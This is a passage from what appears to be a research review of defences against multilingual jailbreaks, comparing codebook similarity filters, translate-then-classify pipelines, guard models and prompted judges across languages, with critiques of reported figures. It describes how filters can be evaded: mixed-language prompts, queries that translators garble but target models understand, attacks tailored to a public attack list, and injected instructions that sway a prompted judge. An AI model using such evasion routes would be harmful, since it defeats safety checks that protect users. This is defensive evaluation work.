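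On Benchmark 3, the reported success rates without a filter are five times too low because the team divided by 500 instead of 100, the number of attacks. For Qwen3-4B with M2M100's Russian translations, the reported rate is 8.2 percent without the filter and 42.9 percent among the attacks that passed it, so a reader could easily conclude that the filter increased the success rate. The correct rate without the filter is 41 percent, and with it 18 percent of all attacks succeed.

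The paper also has two sets of AUCs for BGE-M3. For the translated versions of Benchmark 2, one table gives 0.847 to 0.884 and another 0.977 to 0.991. The higher set is almost certainly right. At one threshold, the filter caught 93.1 percent of M2M100's Russian attacks with a false-positive rate of 4.6 percent. The catch rate can't fall as the false-positive rate rises, so it is at least 93.1 percent over the remaining 95.4 percent of the range:

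AUC ≥ 0.954 × 0.931 ≈ 0.89

The lower table gives 0.854 for this case, which is impossible if the other figures are correct. The two tables also disagree on the English version of Benchmark 3 (0.618 and 0.719), and no similar check shows which figure is right.

Benchmark 2 has problems besides the list-length results that no single threshold could have produced. M2M100's full-list results for Chinese and Arabic are identical to the hundredth of a percent, which suggests another copied row. In English, a threshold of 0.60 supposedly blocks 0.4 percent of harmless prompts and a threshold of 0.649 blocks 2.6 percent, although raising the threshold should not block more prompts.

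Alanova and colleagues describe drawing balanced samples of 500 harmless and 500 unsafe prompts from the larger datasets, but their results for the English version of Benchmark 2 do not match this. The filter caught 91.9 percent of attacks and wrongly blocked 1.0 percent of harmless prompts, and 97.6 percent of the prompts it blocked were attacks. These figures require about 2.3 harmless prompts for every unsafe one, which is the ratio in the complete dataset. The catch rates for Benchmark 2 are therefore probably based on thousands of prompts and more precise than the description implies.

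The catch rates at the 1 percent limit are more trustworthy than the attack counts because they are consistent with the team's more detailed threshold tables, and three embedding models produce the same broad pattern. Someone would still need to rerun the experiment before a deployer could rely on any single number.

### Languages, models and attackers left out

Russian, Chinese and Arabic all have plenty of digital text, so the experiment doesn't show how the filter would perform in Swahili or Amharic. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) evaluated other defences in ten languages, including low-resource ones, so a broader test is feasible. The codebook filter would probably do worse in languages that its embedding model handles less well, although on Benchmarks 3 and 4 it already performs so poorly that it couldn't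 do much worse.

Every non-English prompt was a machine translation of an English one. A native speaker might ask about a local drug, scam or ethnic grievance that no English prompt in the list mentions, and the results on Benchmark 4 suggest that the filter would miss most such requests. The team also did not test prompts that mix languages.

The target models were two small open models and GPT-3.5-turbo, which dates from 2023, so the reported cuts in harmful answers can't be carried over to current frontier models. The catch rates aren't affected, because the filter scores a prompt the same way whichever model receives it. The paper doesn't explain how the team decided that an answer was harmful. On Benchmark 1, M2M100's Russian translations supposedly succeeded 214 times against Qwen3-4B, compared with 60 times for Google's and 14 for the English originals. Clumsy translations may really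 weaken the model's safeguards that much, or the scoring may have counted confused answers as harmful.

The attackers in the experiment didn't know about the filter, so they didn't try to evade it. Chao and colleagues argue that such a defence must be tested with attacks tailored to it, because other attacks give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate. This objection applies especially to the codebook. Its entries come from a public dataset and its embedding model is free to download, so an attacker could learn a good deal about what it blocks. Keeping the list private would help somewhat, but not against harmful requests that resemble nothing in it, which already pass without any effort to evade the filter.

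Alanova and colleagues conclude that similarity alone isn't enough and that the filter should be one layer among several. They used Qwen3Guard to clean the list but don't report how it or any competing filter did on the four test sets. The paper therefore doesn't show whether Benchmark 4 is hard for every filter or only for this one. Ghosh and colleagues found that existing guard models also did poorly on their data, which suggests that the test set is part of the difficulty, but a guard model could do poorly and still catch far more than 3 to 6 percent.

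## Translating the query before checking it

The codebook filter compares a Russian query directly with English attacks. A deployer can instead translate the query into English and pass the translation to any English-language filter. Classifiers trained only on English need translation or similar help. Jiang and colleagues trained one on 540 English prompts and tested it, without translation, in English and ten low-resource languages. It caught only 47.3 percent of the jailbreak attempts.

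### From query to verdict

The pipeline has four steps:

1. Identify the language of the query.
2. If it isn't English, translate it into English.
3. Run an English classifier or a prompted judge on the translation.
4. Block the query, or send the original text to the target model.

A mistake in the first step matters only when the software takes a foreign query for English. If it does this with a Swahili query, the classifier may well give the untranslated text a low score, and in the logs the query will look the same as a harmless English one. When the software takes an English query for a foreign one, the translator returns much the same text and the user waits a little longer. A deployer can avoid the problem by sending every query to the translator, but this delays all English queries too.

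*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) lists mixed-language prompts among the known kinds of attack. These prompts have no single language to identify. If most of a prompt is English, the language-identification software may label all of it English and leave the one harmful sentence, written in another language, untranslated.

A deployer can translate queries with a commercial service, a general language model or a dedicated open model. *AprielGuard* (2025) translated its test prompts with MADLAD-400, an open model that covers more than 450 languages. Commercial services limit the length of a text and sometimes fail. *IndicGuard* (2026), which used Google's service to build a dataset, had to cut long texts at sentence boundaries and repeat failed requests. A live filter has to do this while the user waits. If it lets queries through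 whenever the service is down, an outage leaves all non-English queries unfiltered.

A translation can also lose the harmful part of a request. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, GPT models translated 296 harmful English requests into several languages. For each lower-resource language, a Gemini model judged that 93.6 to 100 percent of the translations kept the harmful intent. Only 202 of the 296 Igbo translations passed a stricter test that required three model judges to accept them. A filter may lose less because it translates into English, which models usually write better.

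General language models sometimes refuse to translate harmful text. Meta researchers saw this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Translate, then Detect* (2025), an experiment on toxic comments. A refusal is a polite English sentence, so a classifier that receives one instead of the translation will probably let the query through. Fine-tuning the model on translation examples reduced refusals in every language. A deployer who may not retrain anything could use a dedicated translation model, which is less likely to refuse, or look for refusals in the output and treat them as failed translations. Blocking every query that appears to trigger a refusal would be too strict, because refusal detectors make mistakes. Annotators who checked a sample of the refusals flagged by the Meta team's detector confirmed all of them in Thai and German but only 40 percent in Levantine Arabic.

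The third step helps a deployer who can't tune for each language. Every query reaches the classifier in English, so a single threshold is more likely to suit them all, although bad translations can still shift the scores.

The filter checks only the English translation, but the target model receives the original query. An attacker therefore only needs a query that the translator gets wrong and the target model understands. Sending the translation to the target model would close this gap, but translation errors would then affect the answer, which would also have to be translated back. These drawbacks probably outweigh the benefit for a customer-service assistant.

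### X-Guard, a worked example

*X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) presents a complete pipeline for 132 languages. It splits the query into sentences, or into groups of words where necessary, and identifies the language of each piece with the free library langdetect. It then joins neighbouring pieces in the same language into blocks. English text goes straight to the safety model, while other text is first translated into English, block by block if the query mixes languages. The safety model, which has 3 billion parameters, writes a short assessment followed by a verdict.

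The splitting seems to help. The researchers wrote 100 prompts, half of them unsafe, that each place a question between two safe ones in different languages. X-Guard judged 83 percent correctly, compared with 62 percent for Llama Guard 3 8B, a guard model that reads the original text. The sample is small, and accuracy doesn't separate missed attacks from false alarms. A prompt that switches language within a sentence would be harder to split.

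The translator is a version of mBART-50, an open model that covers about 50 languages. Upadhayay and Behzadan fine-tuned it on harmful and harmless texts that Google had translated, partly because they suspected that ordinary translators had seen too little harmful text. Its average BLEU score rose from 3.6 to 19.1 in the languages that mBART-50 didn't originally cover. BLEU measures word overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. A deployer who did this fine-tuning would break the condition against retraining, but could meet it by installing an off-the-shelf translator or downloading the one that Upadhayay and Behzadan have released.

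Their main test shows how much a weak translator costs. They took 500 texts in English, had Google translate them into the other languages, and ran everything through the pipeline. The percentages below come from Upadhayay and Behzadan's detailed results:

| | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97% | 70% |
| Unsafe texts caught | 96% | 65% |
| Harmless texts blocked | 1% | 23% |

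The safety model and the underlying texts are the same in both columns, so most of the loss must come from translation or language identification. A simple equation shows how large the damage is. If q is the share of unsafe texts that reach the classifier intact, c the catch rate on those and d the catch rate on damaged ones, then

overall catch rate = q · c + (1 − q) · d

With c at 0.96 and an overall rate of 0.65, q can't exceed 0.68, even if the safety model never caught a damaged text. So at least 32 percent of the unsafe texts lost something the model needed to catch them. A pipeline with the same safety model and d at zero would need a q of at least 0.83 to catch 80 percent, the pass mark proposed earlier. If a modern translator preserved harmful intent as often as the GPT models did in the other direction, the pipeline would catch more than 80 percent.

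The safety model can still catch a harmful query that has been badly translated. One test query in Maithili, a language of India and Nepal, described a plan to burn down a local government office. The English translation mentioned the Gaza Strip and left out the fire, but it kept a phrase about deliberately damaging a building, and the safety model flagged it. The query was caught as much by luck as by design. The filter also blocked 23 percent of harmless texts, which suggests that bad translation also makes harmless text look dangerous.

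X-Guard would probably score lower on real traffic than in these tests. Google's translations were used both to train the translator and to test the system. The test texts were also answers from a model without safeguards, so only the 100 mixed-language prompts tested jailbreak detection. Upadhayay and Behzadan call the system a proof of concept and trace low scores in several languages to specific translation failures.

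### Translation and toxic comments

*Translate, then Detect*, by a team at Meta, is the broadest comparison of classifying translated text with classifying the original. The team gathered ten datasets of toxic and harmless text in 17 languages, all written and labelled by people. They paired translation systems, including GPT-4o and the dedicated translation model NLLB-200, with small open classifiers, and compared these pairs with classifiers run on the original text.

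In 16 languages, the team could test direct classifiers on a different kind of data from their training data, which is the usual situation for a deployer with no labelled examples. The best translation pipeline had a higher AUC than the best of these classifiers in 13 of the 16. Translation raised the AUC from 0.64 to 0.85 in Ukrainian and from 0.75 to 0.96 in Turkish, but lowered it from 0.92 to 0.89 in Levantine Arabic. When the classifiers were trained on data that matched the test set, translation did better in only three of seven languages.

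The count of 13 needs some correction because it includes Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, where translation had AUCs between 0.44 and 0.49. These are worse than guessing, but the direct classifiers did worse still. Hindi and Hebrew also have AUCs below 0.5, with or without translation. The five Indian languages come from a single dataset, so its labels may be reversed or otherwise faulty. In the other ten languages, translation won in nine and raised the AUC by about 0.1 on average. This is a better record than the published one, but it covers only languages with plenty of text. Thai has the least text of the ten, and its AUC was only 0.67 even with translation.

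The team also used the test results to choose the best of about 20 combinations of translator and classifier for each language, which a deployer without labelled prompts can't do. When the team used the same classifier for all languages, translation still did better in 12 of 16, though they continued to pick the best translator for each language.

Translation helped more in languages with more web text and better translations. The team warns that translating could widen the gap between well-served and badly served languages. Amharic looks like an exception. It has by far the least web text, but translation with Llama 3.1 8B gave an AUC of 0.99, the highest of the 17 languages. Someone should replicate that result before a firm with Amharic-speaking customers relies on it.

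The Meta team also compared a small English classifier with Llama 3.1 8B as a prompted judge, giving both the same translations. The classifier was more accurate in six of seven low-resource languages. But if these are the seven languages with the least web text, they include the six whose AUCs were below 0.5, which makes the data doubtful. The comparison also tested only one small judge, from 2024, so it's weak evidence for preferring a classifier to a current model.

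### Polite attacks

A jailbreak attempt can be polite, whereas toxic comments tend to contain insults, slurs or threats. A classifier trained on rude comments would probably let through a request to "kindly explain" how to open a neighbour's front door without a key, whatever the language. Even general models find harm harder to recognise when the wording isn't openly harmful. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites an experiment in which models judging text in 28 languages had difficulty with subtle harm that depends on context.

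This difference could make translation work better or worse for jailbreaks than for toxic text. Slurs often have no equivalent in English, while a polite question uses ordinary words that translators handle well. But the danger of a polite question may lie entirely in one verb or technical term, and if the translator gets that word wrong, the classifier has no angry tone to detect instead. The toxicity results therefore don't establish how well translation works against jailbreaks.

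Few studies have directly tested whether translating queries first helps catch jailbreaks. Jiang and colleagues compared their detector with 14 other methods, none of which translates the query first. In October 2026, Demirkiran and Ernstberger, writing about guards for AI agents, still listed translating text before the guard checks it as an untested remedy.

Hasan, Mehedi and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct test in *Sentra-Guard*. Their system translates each prompt into English and combines three scores: its similarity to stored harmful and safe prompts, the output of a fine-tuned classifier, and a general model's score for whether the text fits the label "harmful". They report that the system caught 94.3 to 99.5 percent of attacks in English, French, Spanish, Arabic and Hindi, with false-positive rates of 0.6 to 2.1 percent. With the same target model, the detection rate for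 Arabic was at most 2.2 points below that for English.

Those figures would nearly meet the pass marks, but several details make them hard to trust. The team set aside 15 percent of a dataset called HarmBench-28K for testing, which would be about 4,200 prompts if the name reflects its size. Yet the main results cover 24,145 harmful prompts, so the test very likely included training data. The general model alone took 385 milliseconds per prompt, but the full system, which contains the same model plus a translator, supposedly takes 47. The classifier also reads only the first 64 tokens, and many role-play attacks are longer.

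Even if its results are accurate, the experiment can't show that translation helps, because Hasan and colleagues don't report results for the same system without translation. The experiment also includes no low-resource languages, and training the classifier would break the first condition. The case for translating jailbreak attempts rests mainly on the toxicity results and on the plausible assumption that a good English filter works on good English translations.

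### Translating or matching directly

The table compares a ready-made translator and English classifier with the codebook filter of Alanova and colleagues.

| | Translate, then classify | Match directly with a codebook |
|---|---|---|
| The three conditions | Met, if a general translator counts as language-neutral | Met, with a public list of attacks and one threshold |
| Work per query | One translation and one classification | One embedding and a quick comparison |
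| Typical misses | Attacks that lose their harmful part in translation | Attacks unlike anything in the list |
| Typical false alarms | Mistranslated harmless queries | Harmless queries on the same subject as an attack |

Translating a query is much slower than embedding it. For a query of 50 tokens, NLLB, with 3.3 billion weights, would need about 165 billion multiplications, eleven times as many as an embedding model that uses 300 million weights. The translator also produces its output one token at a time, so even a powerful processor can't do all the work at once. If English queries skip the translator, only people who write in other languages have to wait longer.

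In return, the deployer can choose a better English filter. The choice of filter matters more than the translation, because translating a query brings a filter roughly to its English level at best. Translating queries before matching them with the codebook would achieve little, because the codebook filter missed nearly all the attacks on Benchmark 4 even in English.

Translation is the better choice if the attacks are varied, the translator is good in the customers' languages and a strong English classifier is available. Direct matching makes more sense if most attackers reuse known templates and users can't wait for a translation, or if the embedding model handles a language better than any translator the firm may use. If machine translation is poor in a language, the translator's nominal support for it isn't enough reason to adopt the pipeline.

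A small test can measure the loss before deployment. The deployer runs the English classifier on MultiJail's original English requests and again on English translations of the Swahili versions. A request that the classifier flags in the original but passes after translation may be an attack lost in translation, and a Swahili speaker can check whether the Swahili version was still harmful. The test will probably underestimate the loss, because text first written in English is easy to translate back into English. *How I Aligned Your Model* points out that translated prompts also keep English-centred names and institutions. The deployer should therefore repeat the test with requests that Swahili speakers wrote themselves.

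## Using a guard model or a prompted judge

A multilingual guard model or a prompted judge estimates directly whether a query is harmful from the text in its original language, so it needs neither a list of attacks nor a translation. Both avoid retraining, new data and language-specific tuning if the deployer uses them without modification.

### From a query to a label

Most guard models are language models that developers have trained further on labelled prompts. A fixed template gives the guard the query, usually with a list of harm categories, and asks for a verdict. Like any language model, the guard then gives a score z to each word that could come next. The scores of the two verdict words can be turned into a probability:

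P(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / [ exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe) ]

If "unsafe" scores 2 and "safe" scores 1, the probability of "unsafe" is 0.73. The deployer can set a threshold on this number or accept whichever word the guard writes.

Some guards give more detail. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard that takes a prompt and, optionally, the target model's answer. It labels each as harmful or safe, lists the categories violated, and indicates whether the answer is a refusal. Qwen3Guard, from the Qwen team, has a third label, "controversial", between "safe" and "unsafe". The deployer has to decide whether to block controversial queries, which has much the same effect as moving a threshold.

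The guard in *CREST* uses an encoder to turn the text into an embedding, and one added layer turns the embedding into a verdict. Such a guard can be much smaller and faster than one that generates text, but it can't explain its decisions.

A prompted judge gets its policy as ordinary text. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), six general models sorted queries into safe, unsafe and dual-use (requests with both good and bad uses). A pharmacy could add a sentence telling the judge that customers may ask about overdoses. A guard model is harder to adjust because what it classifies as harmful depends largely on its training labels. But general models are built to follow instructions, so a prompted judge may follow instructions that an attacker puts in the query.

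### Scores published by guard developers

PolyGuard covers 17 languages, none of them from sub-Saharan Africa. Of its 1.91 million training samples, about 1.47 million are machine translations of an English safety dataset, and the rest come from real conversations with chatbots. For the English dataset, Llama Guard 3 (Meta's guard model) and GPT-4o assigned the harm categories, and a larger Llama model settled their disagreements, usually in favour of a violation.

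People checked 50 samples per language. They agreed only moderately on which texts were harmful, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Their majority verdicts on the originals and the translations matched closely, at 0.94, so translation seems to have preserved the intent of most samples.

Guard developers usually publish an F1 score, which combines the catch rate with precision, the share of blocked prompts that are unsafe:

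F1 = 2 · precision · catch rate / (precision + catch rate)

On a test set that is half unsafe, with a catch rate c and a false-positive rate f, this becomes

F1 = 2c / (1 + c + f)

On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, a filter that catches 85 percent of attacks and blocks 1 percent of harmless prompts has an F1 of 0.91. A filter that catches every attack but blocks 19 percent of harmless prompts has the same F1 and would be unusable. Blocking every prompt gives an F1 of 0.67, or 1 on a set with no harmless prompts, such as MultiJail.

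A filter's F1 score implies a catch rate of at least F1 / (2 − F1). The next table applies this limit to the MultiJail results of Kumar and colleagues. They also tested three online filtering services: OpenAI's moderation service, Google's, and Perspective API, which covers only toxicity.

| Filter | F1, English | F1, multilingual | Lowest possible catch rate: English / multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
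| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 0.94 | 0.86 | 89% / 76% |
| PolyGuard, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.94 | 0.74 | 89% / 58% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 67% / 64% |
| Google moderation | 0.83 | 0.81 | 71% / 68% |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 70% / 50% |
| Perspective API | 0.54 | 0.45 | 37% / 29% |

On MultiJail, precision should be close to 1 and the true catch rates close to these limits, but Kumar and colleagues added their own labels and may have counted a few prompts as harmless. By these limits, none of the online filters reaches the 80 percent pass mark even in English. PolyGuard reaches it in English but probably not on average across the other languages. Vendors can update an online filter at any time, so a deployer should repeat the test in its own languages even if the vendor's documentation lists them all.

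An average also hides how a guard performs in languages its developers left out of training. PolyGuard's training covered five of MultiJail's nine languages other than English, but not Vietnamese, Bengali, Swahili or Javanese. If the guard caught 89 percent in the five, as it did in English, an average of 76 percent would mean it caught only about 60 percent in the other four.

### Languages without safety training

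Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025) directly measured the difference between trained and untrained languages in *MrGuard*. They started with about 30,000 English prompts and had GPT-4o mini write an explanation for each label. GPT-4o mini also translated a sample of the prompts into Arabic, Spanish, Chinese and Russian and judged the translations again. The team discarded any translation whose new label differed from the original.

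After training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on this material, the team trained it further with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct verdicts and making the prompts harder in stages. GPT-4o mini had rewritten some prompts with slang and local places and food. The team graded their difficulty by translating each one back into English and computing its cosine similarity to the original. They counted a prompt as easy if the similarity was above 0.85 and hard if it was 0.7 or less.

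MrGuard's F1 averaged 0.945 on five test sets in the languages it was trained on and 0.932 in three languages in which it had no safety training. On MultiJail, its F1 in those three languages was 0.96, so it caught at least 93 percent of the attacks. The Aegis 2.0 guard, which uses the same base model and about 30,000 English prompts, had an F1 of only 0.19 there. GuardReasoner, an English-only guard that also explains its verdicts, reached 0.78. Explaining a verdict may help a guard apply its English training to other languages, although GuardReasoner had about four times as much English training data as the Aegis guard.

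"Untrained" here means that the safety training didn't include the language. The Llama model had already learned from text in many languages, so these results don't show what would happen in a language that rarely appeared in that text. They are also weak evidence about false positives, since a guard that blocked everything would have scored higher than MrGuard on MultiJail.

F1 scores from different papers can also be impossible to compare. Kumar and colleagues report that Llama Guard 3 scored 0.61 in English and 0.26 across languages on XSafety. Yang and colleagues report that it scored 0.62 on the same test set in the languages they used for training and 0.61 in the others. The teams must have chosen or labelled the prompts differently. Their MultiJail figures for Llama Guard 3 nearly agree, so the comparison between PolyGuard and MrGuard is more credible on MultiJail than on XSafety.

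### Guards and the codebook on the same data

*CREST* reports English F1 scores for several guards on JailbreakBench and AEGIS2.0, the sources of Benchmarks 3 and 4 in the codebook experiment. The codebook's F1 can be calculated from its catch and false-positive rates at a threshold of about 0.66 if we assume equal numbers of unsafe and harmless prompts.

| Filter | JailbreakBench | AEGIS2.0 |
|---|---|---|
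| Codebook | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Blocking everything | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| PolyGuard, larger version | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| CREST, larger version | 0.78 | 0.86 |

The samples may differ, and CREST had an advantage on AEGIS2.0 because its developers trained it on another part of that dataset. But these details can't explain such a wide gap between the codebook and the guards. An F1 of 0.85 means that PolyGuard caught at least 74 percent of the unsafe AEGIS2.0 prompts and, if half the set was unsafe, wrongly flagged at most 34 percent of the harmless ones. The codebook caught only 50 percent of the unsafe prompts there while blocking 29 percent of the harmless ones. Benchmark 4 is therefore hard for the codebook in particular, and a deployer who can run a guard model has little reason to rely on a list of attacks alone.

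The guards are still far from reliable on JailbreakBench's paired requests. Rearranging the F1 equation for a half-unsafe set gives

f = 2c / F1 − 1 − c

If PolyGuard catches 80 percent of the attacks, its F1 of 0.75 implies that it blocks about a third of the harmless requests. The same calculation gives about 1 percent for Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 3 could therefore meet the pass marks on this set in English, depending on how its errors split between missed attacks and blocked harmless requests, but PolyGuard couldn't at its tested setting. PolyGuard scores higher than Llama Guard 3 on AEGIS2.0, so a deployer can't choose between them from a single test set.

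### PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard in eleven languages

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, from October 2026, gives both error rates for PolyGuard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard, whose developers report coverage of 119 languages. The paper's three authors are all tied to Tuteliq, which develops detection systems, and they favour the kind of approach the company takes. But they tested only openly available systems, and they published their code and the result for each case.

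The unsafe texts, about 140 per language, were hateful statements without slurs, profanity or open insults. The harmless texts, at least 418 per language, resembled hate speech on the surface. Some quoted a hateful remark to object to it, and others contained a swear word used only for emphasis. Native-speaking experts wrote or checked the cases. The table shows five of the eleven languages. For Qwen3Guard, only texts it labelled "unsafe" count as blocked.

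| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless blocked / hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless blocked / hate missed | AUC: Qwen3Guard / PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% / 9% | 61% / 1% | 0.84 / 0.87 |
| Mandarin | 23% / 24% | 61% / 6% | 0.80 / 0.77 |
| Polish | 31% / 19% | 64% / 3% | 0.77 / 0.79 |
| Arabic | 29% / 63% | 69% / 16% | 0.59 / 0.59 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 20% / 77% | 57% / 40% | 0.54 / 0.54 |

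PolyGuard's training covered Arabic and Hindi, yet it was hardly better than guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters. With AUCs this low, a new threshold wouldn't fix either guard. Native speakers could tell the cases apart, with a balanced accuracy of 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi.

Both guards missed more hate in Hindi than in any other language. They also blocked the fewest harmless texts there, so checking only false positives would make the Hindi results look good. In Arabic, PolyGuard blocked a larger share of harmless texts than in any other language and missed more hate than in any language except Hindi.

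A larger guard helped little in Arabic and Hindi, where improvement was most needed. In nine of the languages, the average AUC rose from 0.65 for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter version, but AUC rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in Hindi. Under a stricter setting that also blocked "controversial" texts, the smaller Qwen3Guard blocked 78 to 85 percent of harmless texts in ten languages.

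Some of the difference between languages is due to chance, because the hateful statements come from only about 20 sentence templates per language. The larger Qwen3Guard's miss rates in its best and worst languages differed by 68.6 points, but chance alone would produce a gap of about 23.5 points on average if the guard worked equally well in every language. The test cases also differ between languages, so part of the remaining gap may come from how people wrote them.

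These results don't measure how often the guards catch jailbreak attempts, because the guards were built to judge requests to a language model and were tested here on hateful statements. The experiment also included no languages that are usually considered low-resource. It does show that a guard's official support for a language is weak evidence that it can make fine distinctions in that language. It also suggests that PolyGuard scores high on MultiJail because it blocks readily and the test has no harmless prompts that it could wrongly block. Training labels that leaned towards finding a violation may have contributed to this tendency.

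### Six judges with the same policy

Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared their six judges with Llama Guard 4, a later version of Meta's guard, on two groups of queries. The first group had 56 queries about violence, crime and similar subjects. The second had 300 that asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. The table shows what would happen if a deployer filtered the English queries using the judges' labels.

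| Model | Violent or criminal queries passed, blocking only "unsafe" | Same, blocking "dual-use" too | Regulated-field queries stopped, blocking "dual-use" too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (two labels only) | 29% | 29% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 7% | 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21% | 2% | 27% |
| Command A | 27% | 0% | 25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42% | 7% | 19% |
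| Gemma 3 27B | 6% | 0% | 87% |

With the stricter setting, every judge stopped more of the violent or criminal queries than the guard did, and four of the six also stopped fewer of the queries about regulated fields. That's encouraging for a small firm, because the judges had only the safety training their developers had given them as general models. But there were so few violent or criminal queries that each one changes the result by almost two percentage points. They were also plain requests, without the disguises that jailbreak attempts often use.

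The last column shows that, under the same written policy, Llama 3.3 would have blocked about one query in five and Gemma 3 nearly nine in ten. Whether these queries should be blocked is debatable, and an adviser's own customers might send many of them. A deployer who changes judges therefore has to retest for false positives, even if the policy stays the same.

The team translated the queries into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi with Google Translate and found a similar pattern, with somewhat different percentages. The judges also rated the safety of GPT-4o mini's answers in all six languages. For answers about violence and crime, the agreement between a judge's verdicts in different languages (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.75 to 0.80 for four judges, but 0.50 for GPT-4o mini and 0.37 for Command A.

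Command A's verdicts matched 95 percent of the time despite that low alpha. Nearly all the verdicts were the same label, so most would have matched even if the judge had assigned labels at random in the same proportions. Raw agreement is therefore a poor guide to how a judge handles the few texts that matter.

### Judges compared with people

A judge can be consistent and still be wrong, so a tester has to compare its verdicts with those of people who speak the language. The largest official comparison is in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). Safety institutes and government offices from several countries, led by Singapore's, tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. Another language model judged the answers, and human annotators reviewed its verdicts.

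The judge and the annotators disagreed in 18.9 percent of cases in Japanese, 15.0 percent in Telugu, 10.6 percent in Mandarin, 8.9 percent in Farsi, 8.3 percent in French and 6.7 percent in Korean. They disagreed in 5 percent or less in English, Swahili, Malay and Cantonese. How well-resourced a language is evidently doesn't predict how well a judge will do, since Japanese had the most disagreement and Swahili was among the languages with the least. The Cantonese test was easier, however, because it had no jailbreak prompts.

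These disagreement rates make the judge look better than it is, because most answers were acceptable. The annotators accepted 85.1 percent of one model's answers and 73.7 percent of the other's, so a judge that approved everything would have disagreed with them on only about 15 percent of the first model's answers and 26 percent of the second's. The 18.9 percent disagreement rate in Japanese is poor by comparison, although the share of acceptable answers in Japanese may differ from the average.

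Jailbreak prompts caused the most disagreement in every non-English language that had them. The judge missed malicious intent, gave too little weight to the safer of two conflicting instructions, and had trouble with prompts that mixed languages. Across all categories, its most common mistake was approving answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. A written policy could address that mistake with an instruction to ignore warnings and assess what the rest of the answer enables.

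Vij and colleagues ran most tests only once and had few annotators per language, some of whom changed their minds when they saw a case again. The Canadian team that reviewed the Cantonese answers found that the right verdict can depend on the country. One prompt concerned copyright in a T. S. Eliot poem that is already in the public domain in Canada. A judge can't settle such a case unless the policy names the jurisdiction.

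Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, offer a more favourable result for 12 South Asian languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Odia and Urdu. GPT-4o labelled 60,000 answers from ten models as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. Eighteen bilingual annotators checked a sample of 3,000. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

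Kappa between GPT-4o and the annotators was about 0.64. If the annotators used the four labels as often as GPT-4o did, chance agreement would be about 34 percent and observed agreement about 76 percent. So GPT-4o and a person disagreed on roughly one answer in four. Many of those disagreements involved borderline cases, and the annotators agreed with one another only slightly more on this task, at 0.67.

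In both experiments the judge labeled answers, as a filter on the target model's output would. Agreement on answers may not carry over to incoming queries. A query can be harder to judge because it may leave its purpose unstated, whereas instructions for a crime are visible in an answer. But the judge of a query doesn't have to interpret a model's half-refusals and disclaimers. The judges in all these experiments are older or smaller than the strongest models of late 2026, so a current one may do better.

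### Having the target model check itself

A deployer who doesn't want to run a second model can instruct the target model to check its own answers. Atil and colleagues tested such a self-verification prompt on six models in ten languages, using plain harmful requests and two kinds of jailbreak, and reported how much it reduced the rate of unsafe answers.

The check reduced GPT-4o's unsafe answers by 59 to 100 percent in every setting where the model had given any without it. One jailbreak drew unsafe answers to 82 percent of Bengali requests without the check and 25 percent with it. For the same attack in English, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 99.0 to 97.5 percent. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the check raised the rate from 47.5 to 84.5 percent.

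Percentages of this kind can exaggerate small changes. On one set of plain English requests, the check made Qwen2.5-7B a reported 1,500 percent worse. Unsafe answers rose from 3 in 520 to about 48, which is serious but less dramatic than the percentage suggests. Overall, the check worked well with the two strongest models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and was unreliable with the others.

Languages with high rates of unsafe answers before the check still tended to have high rates after it (correlation 0.88). A model that fails to refuse a request in Telugu may also fail to recognise the harm in its Telugu answer. A separate, stronger judge avoids at least part of that problem because it may not share the target model's weaknesses.

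### What extra training can add

A firm with engineers can drop the no-training constraint and train its own detector. English examples alone are unlikely to be enough, since Jiang and colleagues' English-only classifier performed poorly. But translating and checking thousands of prompts in every language the firm might need is expensive, and *CREST* tests a way to do this for only a few languages.

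The method starts with XLM-R, an open text encoder trained on 100 languages. The CREST team, at the security firm Repello AI, translated MultiJail into all 100 and averaged the encoder's output for each language, which gave one point per language. They grouped these points into eight clusters and picked one or two languages from each, 13 in total. Then they translated about 30,000 labelled English prompts into the other 12 languages and trained the encoder on all of them. They hoped that training in Hindi would also help with Marathi, because the encoder represents the two similarly.

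Experiments with single training languages support that idea. A version trained only in Hindi had an average F1 of 0.863 in six languages of the Indic cluster, compared with 0.827 for a version trained only in Chinese. In Sindhi, the Hindi version scored 0.861, slightly more than the 0.856 of a version trained on Sindhi. In Assamese, a version trained on Assamese did slightly better than the Hindi version, with 0.847 against 0.839. Translating the training data into Sindhi and Assamese would therefore have gained almost nothing.

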